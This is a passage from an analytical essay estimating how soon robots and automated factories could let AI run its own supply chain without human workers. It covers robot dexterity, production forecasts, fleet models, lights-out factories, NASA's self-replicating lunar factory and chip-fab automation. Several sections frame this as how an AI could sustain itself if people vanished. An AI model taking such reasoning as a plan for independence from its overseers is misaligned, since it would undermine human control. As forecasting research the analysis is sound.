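The results don't refute Brooks, however. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who explains that folding laundry suits robots without a sense of touch because they can see whether they have hold of the cloth, and a precision of one to three centimeters is good enough. Seating a cable in a server or threading a bolt takes much finer movement. The robot was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, though in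 another it missed a toy on its first attempt, changed its angle and tried again without help.

A success rate of 56 percent is also far too low for industry. A robot that attempted 50 such jobs in a shift would fail at 22. At 99 percent it would fail once every two shifts, which might be tolerable if another robot could clear up afterward. Nobody knows how long that improvement will take. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99 percent proved very hard.

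Robot makers have started to add touch sensing. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the previous model already used fingertip sensors and palm cameras, so Brooks's claim that Figure relies on vision alone is out of date. The sensing is still crude compared with a person's. Le Fil Robotique's *Evo-DexBench* (2026) describes an October 2026 dexterity test in which simulated robot hands have 123 touch sensors, less than 1 percent of the 17,000 receptors in a human hand. A robot may not need that many, but nobody has shown how many it does need.

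There is much less evidence about durability. In October 2026, Figure's chief executive announced that a Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles in 1.2 million steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The aim was to run the robot until something broke. Nine days is 216 hours, but a robot working 16 hours a day for four years would have to last more than 23,000 hours. The test also put no wear on the hands, and a cable supplied the power.

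Hands and arms may well be the weak point. Figure's previous robots helped build more than 30,000 cars at a BMW factory. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says Figure redesigned the electronics in the forearms and wrists because of what it learned there about reliability. Figure has since put 40 of the newer robots to work in the same factory.

Counts of robots sold reveal nothing about these problems. By late October 2026 the Chinese company AGIBOT had built 20,000 robots in total and claimed 43 percent of the world market for humanoids, according to 温 (2026), in *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*. At the same event, AGIBOT proposed a measure of useful work, which it calls Worken:

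Worken = active robots × hours of autonomous work × output relative to a person.

A million robots that each worked 16 hours a day at half a person's speed would do the equivalent of 8 million hours of human work a day. The number of hours each robot works is the hardest of these figures to establish. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, points out that a robot's switched-on time often includes interventions by operators, resets, and pauses to let overheated joints cool. He also expects arguments about output, because a robot can look efficient if its maker defines the task narrowly enough.

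The autumn results support Cotra and Binder on household chores, where control was clearly the main limit. Robots' bodies may still be the bigger obstacle for heavy or delicate industrial work, and a nine-day treadmill run is too little evidence to rule that out.

### Forecasts of the first capable robot

No one seems to have formally surveyed roboticists on this question, and well-known individuals disagree widely. Scientific American contrasts Brooks with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem." Brooks wrote six months later that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. That would be late 2035 at the earliest, and robots able to do most industrial work would presumably come years later. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for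 robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

Brooks expects plenty of robots within 15 years. He thinks they will have wheels, varying numbers of arms and often simple grippers, and that people will still call them humanoids. If a forecaster asks about "humanoids" by 2040, his answer could therefore match the optimists'. For AI production, only the work a robot can do matters, and a wheeled machine with three arms would do as well as one with legs in a chip factory, though not on a power line.

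Open forecasting questions cover only parts of the problem. The closest to industrial work is Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. In June 2026, its 19 forecasters had a combined estimate of August 13, 2030. Building a computer requires handling several parts precisely at once, which tidying toys doesn't test. But the parts are standardized, and a robot that could do this would still be far from able to repair a flooded substation.

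Two other questions are about robot sales and prices. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers sales for domestic tasks before 2031, and its 23 forecasters expected 3.47 million in October 2025. The 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video cost less than $20,000?* put the chance at 74 percent in July 2026, up from 45 percent in October 2025. However, a robot could learn a task from video and still do it badly.

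Traders in the play-money market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030* put the chance at 49 percent in December 2025, nine months before Figure's tests in the 30 homes.

These forecasts fit the short robotics timeline better than the long one, though forecasters who choose to answer questions about robots may be unusually optimistic about them. Recent progress in AI also supports the short timeline. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which should improve robot control faster than it improves fingers and motors. A reasonable guess is a 35 percent chance that capable robots exist by 2033, a 40 percent chance that they arrive between then and 2045, and a 25 percent chance that they don't exist until 2045 or later. Someone sure that control is the only obstacle should put much more probability on the earliest dates.

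### How fast factories could build them

Once a robot could do the work, manufacturers would still need to make it in large numbers. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of each type manufacturers made worldwide in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
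| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the trend in humanoid robot production continued, companies would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this figure, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. If humanoid output instead doubled as fast as that of four-legged robots, it would reach 2.4 million in 2031. At the rate for robotic arms, it would be 27,000.

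None of these trends includes a sudden leap in what robots can do. Denain and Rivière therefore looked at cases where a war or another emergency raised demand for complicated goods. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high as before. American output of fighter planes, for example, had been growing 1.25-fold a year and grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

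They then imagined robots becoming able to replace manual workers at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. If production grew at wartime rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their own estimate is lower, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. In China, building a robot factory would take six to nine months with an unlimited budget, while most Western countries would need two years or more. Converting an American car plant might take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

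The parts most likely to run short are high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints. Denain and Rivière's fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year and 2 million of the cycloidal type, so each would limit output to

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

even if no other industry used any. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Manufacturers' existing plans would roughly quadruple supply by 2030. A surge in demand could increase it 10 to 30 times, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

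Considering both factories and gears, Denain and Rivière think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

The dispute about bodies also affects production. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most companies adopted hands that complicated, each robot might need three times as many reducers, so a supply that could have equipped 10 million robots would equip only about 3 million. The fingers would also need much smaller reducers than the other joints, and existing suppliers might not be able to make enough of them. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would slow the first years of growth much, because warehouses and light manufacturing can use robots with simpler hands.

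AI wouldn't need humanoids for every job. The same surge could produce 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030, and some could do inspections or carry an arm for simple repairs. The limit on humanoids is still a useful guide because most machines that lift and turn things need similar gears.

### From the first robot to a full fleet

AI would need about 1.4 million robots to run its own share of today's infrastructure, or 19 million if it had to keep whole power grids and the entire chip industry running. Both figures include the robots that repair other robots. When that many robots would exist depends on how fast production grows and how long each robot lasts.

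In the short robotics timeline, the first capable robot appears at the end of 2031. Manufacturers make 300,000 the next year while they build new factories, then 800,000, then 2 million. By the end of the third year they are making robots at a rate of about 2.8 million a year, within the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable three years after a surge begins. Output then doubles every year. A quarter of the robots in service at the start of each year wear out by its end, so robots last about four years on average. Nobody has run capable robots for long enough to know whether that lifespan is realistic.

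| Year | Built (millions) | Worn out (millions) | Working at year's end (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2033 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2034 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 2035 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| 2036 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| 2037 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 25.4 |

The world would then have 1.4 million capable robots in 2034 and 19 million in 2037. Binder is more optimistic about production and expects output to reach tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI being able to do all human cognitive work.

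For the long timeline, suppose the first capable robot appears at the end of 2045 because good hands and durable joints proved very hard to make. Manufacturers need new supply chains for these parts, so they make only 75,000 robots in 2046, and output grows by 60 percent a year. As before, a quarter of the fleet wears out each year. The fleet then reaches 100 million robots after 15 years, the middle of Lee's range of 10 to 20.

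| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| First robot able to do most manual industrial work | End of 2031 | End of 2045 |
| 1.4 million working robots | 2034 | 2051 |
| 19 million working robots | 2037 | 2057 |
| 100 million working robots | 2039 | 2060 |

The gap between the first capable robot and a fleet of 1.4 million is about three years on the short timeline and six on the long one. It could be much shorter on either timeline if better software were all that robots still needed. By 2045, manufacturers might have spent two decades making less capable robots for warehouses and homes. If an AI then learned to control those robots properly, millions of them could be able to do the work within months, provided they were strong and durable enough.

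The gap could also be larger, because these totals include every capable robot in the world, and most would be building houses, packing boxes or making more robots. If only a tenth worked in AI production, their number would not reach 1.4 million until the world had 14 million capable robots, in 2037 on the short timeline and 2056 on the long one. If people vanished, an AI could reassign the other robots, but it would have to transport them, for example from kitchens in Ohio to chip factories in Taiwan.

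How quickly robots wear out has little effect on these dates. If robots lasted one year instead of four, each date in the second table would be at most two years later, because most robots in a fast-growing fleet are new. Wear-out matters much more once the fleet stops growing. Keeping 1.4 million robots in service takes 350,000 new ones a year if they last four years, 1.4 million if they last one year, and 17 million if they last a month.

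Many breakdowns would require a repair rather than a new robot. In Lee's example, a robot works 16 hours a day and its elbow motor fails every week, after 112 hours of work. If another robot needs 28 hours to fix it, repairs take up a quarter of the fleet's working time, which the estimate of 1.4 million already allows for. If each repair took 112 hours, repairs would take up all of the fleet's working time.

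Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the robot factories. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. At the same ratio, replacing 350,000 worn-out robots a year would take only 1,400 to 4,200 people. But the American robot maker Agility plans far more staff per robot at its factory, and the suppliers of gears, motors and sensors employ many others. If all these people stopped working and no machines replaced them, a fleet of 1.4 million robots would shrink to about 330,000 in five years.

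## What unstaffed factories and robot-built robots show about replication speed

A robot fleet could maintain its own numbers only if machines also did the work in robot factories. Some companies say they are already close to this. A lights-out factory runs for some period with no production workers inside, and the best-known example, in Japan, makes robots.

An unstaffed factory shows only that machines can repeat a process that engineers have set up, using materials that somebody has delivered, until something breaks or runs out. To copy itself, an automated industry would also have to do the repairs, make the parts that suppliers now provide, and build new factories. The slowest of these tasks would determine how fast it grew.

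### FANUC and the 30-day figure

FANUC makes industrial robots, machine tools and electronic controls at several sites in Japan. Articles about lights-out manufacturing often report that FANUC's robots build about 50 other robots every 24 hours and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Both numbers appear on the website of the Swiss university EPFL and in Machine Design's *Barely There*. *Lights out manufacturing and its impact on society* (Tracy, 2016) attributes the 30-day figure to a 2003 CNN article.

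The company's American branch, FANUC Robotics (2006), gave the same figure, as 720 hours, for a much narrower task. At a trade show in Chicago, it displayed a small version of a system that was running in Japan. One robot picked metal parts out of a pile, another loaded them into a machine tool, and a third removed the rough edges and stacked the finished parts. FANUC also links its "long hours" of unmanned operation to machining. So the 30 days probably refers to cutting metal parts, not assembling robots. It also probably describes what the system could do rather than a timed run.

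Even for machining, 30 days is a long time. According to Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019), a newer Japanese machine-tool plant runs unmanned for up to 72 hours. If a group of machines needs a person once every 100 hours on average, it has a 49 percent chance of running for 72 hours without help, but less than a one in 1,000 chance of running for 30 days. To have an even chance of lasting 30 days, it would have to average about 1,040 hours between problems. A factory with 13 such groups would then have only about a one in 8,000 chance of all of them lasting 30 days.

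FANUC's parts factory at Tsukuba, which opened in 2018, has 13 groups, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how robots pick unsorted pieces of metal from bins, load them into the machines, smooth the edges and take the parts to be measured. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping. A conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door. The company is still trying to automate visual inspection and screw checks.

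People also remain in the factories. Tilley reports in *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* that a FANUC plant in Oshino where robots make robots has four workers per shift. Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots* quotes a Bloomberg report that about 80 percent of the company's assembly work is automated. FANUC says people assemble machine-tool spindles alongside robots. A company vice president once boasted of turning off the heat and air conditioning as well as the lights, but FANUC now controls the temperature at Tsukuba, partly to protect workers from heatstroke.

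FANUC makes an unusually large share of its own equipment, including motors and controllers. Its machine tools cut parts for its robots, and its robots help assemble its machine tools. This is probably the closest any company has come to a closed loop in which machines make each other. But people do several of the steps, and FANUC buys many of its high-precision reducers from another Japanese company, Nabtesco.

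### Shavers, phones and night shifts

| Factory | Product | Reported time without people | Who remains | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | Robots and their parts | 30 days, probably for machining only | Four workers per shift at one plant | Reducers, chips, metal |
| Philips, Netherlands | Electric shavers | No figure | Nine production workers | Metal, plastic, electronics |
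| Xiaomi, Beijing | Phones | No figure, though the lines run day and night | Maintenance staff and engineers | Chips, screens, cameras, batteries |
| ABA-PGT, Connecticut (2002) | Plastic gears | One night | Day staff | Plastic |
| Evans Findings, Rhode Island (2002) | Small metal parts | 7.5 hours | 49 employees | Metal |

Philips has 128 robots and nine production workers at its shaver plant, or more than 14 robots per worker. Shavers suit fixed robots because the factory makes a few products in huge numbers and seldom has to change what the robots do. The nine workers don't include the technicians who keep the robots working, so we can't tell from this figure how many technicians the plant needs.

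Xiaomi opened its phone plant in 2024, with a planned output of 10 million phones a year. That is about one phone every three seconds if the plant never stops, not one every second, as many news reports said. The components that are hardest to make arrive finished, so the plant automates the last steps of a process that employs people at hundreds of suppliers.

The two American companies are more informative because The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) also reported their difficulties. ABA-PGT's president, Samuel Pierson, first tried running two machines unattended in 1974, but they couldn't keep making accurate parts for hours. He tried again after seeing better machines in 1993, and put the machines in a separate building so that nobody would fiddle with them. He thought workers tended to keep a faulty process going instead of fixing the cause. Evans Findings ran one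 shift a day without people, but that shift made only about 5 percent of the company's products.

Another machine shop ran well unattended until a metal-bending tool broke one night while the shop was working with a costly alloy. The machine could not alert anyone. According to a professor who visited, the damage wiped out the company's profit for the quarter.

### General Motors and Tesla

In 1982 General Motors began a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, to make axles with as few workers as possible. Its chief executive, Roger Smith, wanted to match the efficiency of Japanese carmakers and turned to FANUC for help. The plant never reached lights-out operation, and Tracy describes a 1992 New York Times article as a kind of obituary for it. Around 2000, a WardsAuto journalist recalled that lights-out factories had seemed inevitable in the early 1980s, but said nobody was predicting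 them anymore, even 50 years out.

IBM had similar hopes for assembling printers. Steve Ward, one of its managers, told The Wall Street Journal that getting "the last person out cost a ton of money." The company gained more by designing products that were easier to assemble.

Tesla repeated the experiment with its Model 3 car. It planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 but didn't reach that rate until the end of June 2018, after removing a complicated network of conveyors and adding an assembly line in a tent. One robot kept failing to pick up the fiberglass mats that went on top of the battery, until engineers found that the car was no noisier without the mats and got rid of them. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, wrote that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation his own mistake.

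These failures are weaker evidence against self-sufficient AI than they may seem. A company removes its last worker only if that costs less than the worker's wages, but an AI that expected to lose all its workers would have a reason to pay far more. Soft mats and misaligned parts were difficult for robots that followed fixed programs, but robots that can see and adapt may handle them well. The delays are stronger evidence, because Tesla had plenty of money and engineers and still needed an extra six months to make a new line work. An automated industry would face such problems with every new kind of factory it built, though AI might solve them faster.

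### Humanoids in humanoid factories

Several makers of humanoid robots have said that their robots will help build more robots. Agility planned to have its robots move containers in its Oregon factory. In February 2025, Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced that Apptronik's humanoids would sort parts, deliver them to production lines and do simple assembly in the factories that would build the humanoids. A month later, Figure announced a California factory with an initial capacity of 12,000 humanoids a year, where its robots would carry materials and assemble some components.

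A robot that carries a box across the factory is helping to build robots, but it may be doing only a small fraction of the work. Denain and Rivière report that Agility's factory makes about 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and that the company still expects to need a staff of 500 to make its planned 10,000 a year. In all of these factories, people at other companies also make many of the parts.

Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to become crucial eventually, but only after manufacturers have deployed a large number of capable ones.

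### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed design for a factory that could copy itself is more than 40 years old. In 1979 Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said the technology already existed and that developing the machine would take "a decade or so." The leaders of NASA's 1980 summer study tried to avoid the subject because it was controversial. According to Freitas and Merkle, Frosch visited the study and insisted that somebody work on it, and four participants formed a new team. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) contains the results.

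The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Its robots would put up a small solar array, and five of them would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs. After a year the seed would be a factory 120 meters across, under a roof of solar panels. Mining robots would dig soil around the edge, chemical plants would separate it into materials, and other machines would cast and cut these into parts. Assembly robots would build more machines from the parts. The factory would use about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

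The team assumed both the mass and the replication time. It chose 100 tons partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried that much to the Moon, and one year as a reasonable trial value. It then estimated that making 100 tons a year would take 63 to 146 tons of machinery, which was roughly consistent with the two assumptions. Nobody had built the machines to measure how fast they worked.

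Other space planners assumed different speeds. Participants in a workshop held just before the study imagined factories in the asteroid belt that would take five years to replicate themselves. Freitas and Merkle quote a plan for partly self-replicating factories on the Moon and in space that might double in as little as two months, with pilot plants by 2000. All of these times are guesses, and the longest is 30 times the shortest.

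Replication speed also depends on how the factories divide the work. If each one spends a year building its own copy, there are 512 after ten working years. If they all work together on one copy at a time, *N* factories finish it in 1/*N* of a year, so the total grows about 2.7-fold a year. The study's table gives 12,367 factories after ten years in this case, 24 times as many with the same machines. The doubling time falls from 12 months to about eight. Groups of ten would get most of this benefit, but each group would have to build a 100-ton factory in five weeks.

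### Why the last few percent was hardest

The target in earlier studies of manufacturing in space was 90 to 96 percent closure, with vitamin parts making up the rest. NASA's team aimed for 100 percent of materials and parts. Freitas and Merkle note that the design even included a chip plant, estimated at 7 tons. A plant that size would be far too small to make modern AI chips, since one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines weighs more than the whole seed.

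Rare elements were one reason that full closure was so difficult. To make one kilogram of machinery, the factory has to process enough soil to supply every element in it. For element *n*, the amount of soil in kilograms is

*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ ÷ (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ),

where *O*ₙ is the element's share of the machinery, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil, and *E*ₙ is the fraction the factory can extract, which the team took to be 93 percent. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminum, so machinery that was 10 percent aluminum would need only 1.6 kilograms of soil to supply it. Copper makes up just 14.4 parts per million. If 1 percent of the machinery were copper, the factory would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery.

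The factory can extract several elements from the same soil, so the total amount of soil it needs depends on whichever element is hardest to get. That is why full closure took so much more soil than 90 percent closure. The team limited the amount by designing the factory without most rare elements, for example by using aluminum wires insulated with spun basalt.

On Earth, where ores are much richer, machine parts would be a bigger problem than elements. A machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own, and the factory may not be able to make those either. Suppose each missing part requires *r* further new parts on average. The total number needed for each original gap is

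1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, closing one gap takes two new parts in total. If *r* is 0.9, closing it takes ten, and if *r* is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. The list must end somewhere, since existing industry makes its own machines, but the team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

The team's proposed program also shows that assembling robots is far from replicating them. First, robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from large components that people supplied. Next, they would start from smaller parts, such as chips, motors and gears. Finally, they would build the machines that make the parts. Today's humanoid makers are mostly trying to automate the first two steps. NASA never funded the program, and Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981.

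### All of the assembly and 30 percent of the parts

A simple example shows what happens when robots take over assembly first. Suppose making a robot takes 100 hours of work, 20 for final assembly and 80 for making the parts from raw materials. People supply 5.6 million hours of work a year, enough for 56,000 robots.

Now robots take over all of the assembly and 30 percent of the parts-making. Each new robot still needs

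0.7 × 80 = 56 hours of human work.

If the former assembly workers can all learn to make parts, output rises by 79 percent to 100,000 robots a year (5.6 million ÷ 56), but this gain happens only once. The table shows what follows if the robots' capacity for their share of the work doubles every year while the human workforce grows by 10 percent a year.

| Year | Robots the machines could assemble | Robots the human-made parts allow | Robots built |
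|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 121,000 | 121,000 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 133,000 | 133,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 146,000 | 146,000 |

By the fifth year, more than 90 percent of the assembly capacity is idle. Output doubles about every seven years, the same rate as the human workforce, no matter how quickly robots can assemble each other. If the workforce didn't grow and a quarter of the robots wore out each year, the fleet would never exceed 400,000.

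Automating more of the parts-making raises the limit on how many robots can be built each year, as Binder's argument about the last few tasks implies. If robots did 90 percent of that work, the original workforce would be enough for 700,000 new robots a year. If they did 99 percent, it would be enough for 7 million.

But a shortage of one part may not show up in an average. If robots made every motor, casing and cable but no reducers, output would depend entirely on the people who made reducers.

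### From assembly speed to doubling time

A factory can build robots quickly even if duplicating all the equipment it depends on would be slow. A factory that uses 1,000 robots and builds 50 a day makes as many as it uses in 20 days. But a second factory would also need machine tools, foundries, motor plants, power equipment and much else. If robots were, for illustration, 2 percent of the value of all this equipment, and the rest took as long to make per dollar, doubling everything would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

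Forethought reports that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. It tentatively estimates that an industry with all its labor automated could double in about a year using current physical technology. NASA's team also used a one-year doubling time, but it assumed that figure, so this isn't independent support.

While people still make essential parts, the industry can't grow for long faster than the slowest supplier that relies on human workers. Reducer manufacturers' current expansion plans imply a doubling roughly every two years. Once machines do all the work, one to three years seems a reasonable range for the first doublings. A forecast of a few months would need evidence that machines could build and equip whole factories that quickly, including the factories that make machine tools, and no existing lights-out plant provides such evidence.

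### Checking a claim of full automation

Fanuc has announced that it can make 11,000 robots a month in "fully automated factories." These questions help show what such a claim means:

- **Does it cover one group of machines, the whole site, or the suppliers as well?** FANUC's 30 days probably applied to groups of machine tools.
- **How long was the longest run that somebody actually recorded?** A design target or a demonstration is much weaker evidence.
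- **Who was inside or on call?** The count should include maintenance staff, inspectors, programmers and remote operators.
- **How much human work went into what arrived from outside?** Weight and price can both mislead, since a small bearing or chip may depend on thousands of people.
- **Who fixes the machines, and who makes their replacements?** A factory can run for a month without people and still fail within a year.
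- **Could output double if the suppliers' output didn't?** If not, the factory has automated assembly but can't replicate.
- **Have machines built and started a second factory, and how long did it take?** This is the only direct measurement of a doubling time.

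## Replacing chips without human workers

Even a factory where robots built robots would probably buy its chips from somebody else. Chip factories, called fabs, are among the most automated in the world, but none runs without people.

Chipmaking will probably be the last part of AI production to run without human workers. The work people still do in fabs takes rare skills, and every fab relies on thousands of suppliers that are harder to automate than the fab itself. But an AI might not need the whole industry. It could perhaps keep running for decades by rationing existing chips or making simpler ones.

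### From quartz to a working chip

A chip starts as quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen. A furnace removes the oxygen, and a chemical plant purifies the silicon until it contains less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Another plant melts the silicon in a crucible, pulls out a single large crystal and saws it into wafers 30 centimeters across. The crucible has to be made of extremely pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina.

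The fab then builds circuits on the wafer in layers. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine prints a pattern on it. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, deposit metal or insulation, and polish the wafer flat. An advanced chip takes 1,000 or more steps over about three months. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer and joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from other fabs.

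Almost every step has to work. If each of 1,000 steps ruins a fraction *d* of the chips, the share that still work at the end, called the yield, is

(1 − *d*)^1000.

The yield is 90 percent if *d* is 0.01 percent and 37 percent if *d* is 0.1 percent. If *d* is 1 percent, only about one chip in 23,000 works.

### What people still do in a fab

Machines already do most of the routine work in chip fabs. TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that an automated system carries wafers around its fabs and that AI helps decide which machine processes which wafer next. Machine learning also helps control the process, inspect wafers for defects and detect failing equipment.

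People in chip factories mostly look after the machines. According to a TSMC job advertisement (2026), equipment technicians in Arizona service machines before they fail and then inspect the results by eye, respond to error messages, look for the causes of defects and manage spare parts. They work 12-hour shifts, spend more than 90 percent of their time on the factory floor, and some may have to deal with fires and chemical spills. Engineers install new machines and work out why yields have dropped.

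TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ 6,000 people, or about 2,000 each. In the middle case of the earlier robot estimate, each fab would need only about 800 robots, so the number of robots is a minor problem. The main problem is making robots that can take apart a vacuum chamber, clean it and reassemble it without leaving a speck of dust.

### What chipmakers mean by "autonomous"

Samsung and SK hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, have both set goals for 2030. According to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics to push shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030*, Samsung will convert all its factories into "autonomous" ones, which apply AI throughout manufacturing. A factory could meet that definition and still employ thousands of people. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* describes a much more ambitious goal, running the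 company's fabs with no human labor.

SK hynix wants autonomous fabs mainly to increase output. Its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, said that new fabs take a long time to build, so the company also has to get more from its existing ones (The Korea Times, *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030*, 2026). The Elec reports that SK hynix rated its fabs at Level 3 to 4 on a scale where Level 5 is full autonomy. At those levels, many processes run without constant monitoring by operators. TSMC calls its goal "intelligent manufacturing" and wants robots and software to make its employees more productive.

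Samsung's schedule makes a fab without workers by 2030 look very unlikely. According to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, the company has set up a robotics team to take over the remaining manual work, including maintaining equipment, delivering parts and managing the building. It plans to choose partner companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using the robots in 2028. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects preventive maintenance to come first. Samsung would then have two years to go from its first maintenance robots to a fab without workers by 2030.

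GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, is about as far along. Two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have made more than 90,000 inspections beneath its Singapore fab, with a 99 percent mission success rate, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). They read gauges and measure temperatures but don't repair anything. GlobalFoundries will start testing Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid in early 2027, partly to find out which jobs a humanoid could do in a fab, according to 최's *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입* (2026).

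The trade association SEMI published a white paper in 2026 on automating preventive maintenance. Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, summarizes its findings:

- Preventive maintenance still relies heavily on manual work.
- More than 97 percent of the logistics for components isn't designed for robots.
- On average, more than eight years separate the industry's recognition that it needs standards for autonomous fabs from their use in manufacturing.

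SEMI blames the delay on a lack of common standards rather than on technology. Samsung, SK hynix and the American memory maker Micron are reportedly still working on a common way to charge mobile robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). But SEMI writes standards, so it may overestimate their importance. Samsung also wouldn't need a year of evaluation if suitable robots already existed.

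### The machines and chemicals behind a fab

A fab can't replace its own equipment. Each extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine contains about 100,000 parts. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light, and almost perfectly smooth mirrors direct it onto the wafer. ASML assembles these machines, but the German companies Trumpf and Zeiss make the lasers and the mirrors, and ASML has about 5,000 suppliers. Specialists spend months installing each machine at the customer's fab.

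Fabs also use up materials constantly. TSMC lists five major suppliers for each of five categories: raw wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases, and polishing supplies. These companies have suppliers of their own. For example, neon for the lasers in older lithography machines often comes from air-separation equipment at steelworks. An AI couldn't stockpile all these materials, because many photoresists expire within a year.

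In the debate between Cotra and Lee, moderator Clara Collier pointed out that companies may have less reason to automate these distant suppliers than to automate TSMC. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because their training was broad. If she is right, nobody will have to design a special machine for every job in a photoresist plant. But the suppliers' automation would then have to wait for general-purpose robots, even if specialized machines could run a fab sooner.

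### Would the knowledge disappear with the workers?

Lee guessed that the fabs might take decades to restart if every chip worker vanished, because the workers' knowledge would be harder to replace than their manual labor. Cotra replied that companies would train AI to do the work for profit, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by experiment.

Lee doubts the first reply because he isn't sure that workers are what limits chip production. He expects that machines already do most routine tasks in fabs, and asks whether a fab would run much faster without people. If it wouldn't, replacing them would save only their wages. TSMC employs more than 90,000 people at an average of about $136,000 a year in pay and benefits, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. That comes to about $12 billion, or a tenth of TSMC's 2025 revenue of roughly $120 billion, so a 10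 percent increase in output would bring in about as much revenue as the company spends on its entire payroll.

Cotra answers that the profit would come mainly from building more fabs, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Staffing is one obstacle. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reports that the area has far too few qualified workers for the company's planned growth. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the hardest part is moving the Taiwanese experts' knowledge to America. If so, companies would have another reason to teach that knowledge to AI.

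Some of this knowledge is already in a form that AI could use. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system between 2013 and 2025, or about 140 a day. Some may be trivial, but the entries record the kind of detail that Lee thinks textbooks leave out. Technicians can also learn the basic skills in months rather than decades, since TSMC's training for new technicians in Arizona lasts two to four months (TSMC 2025).

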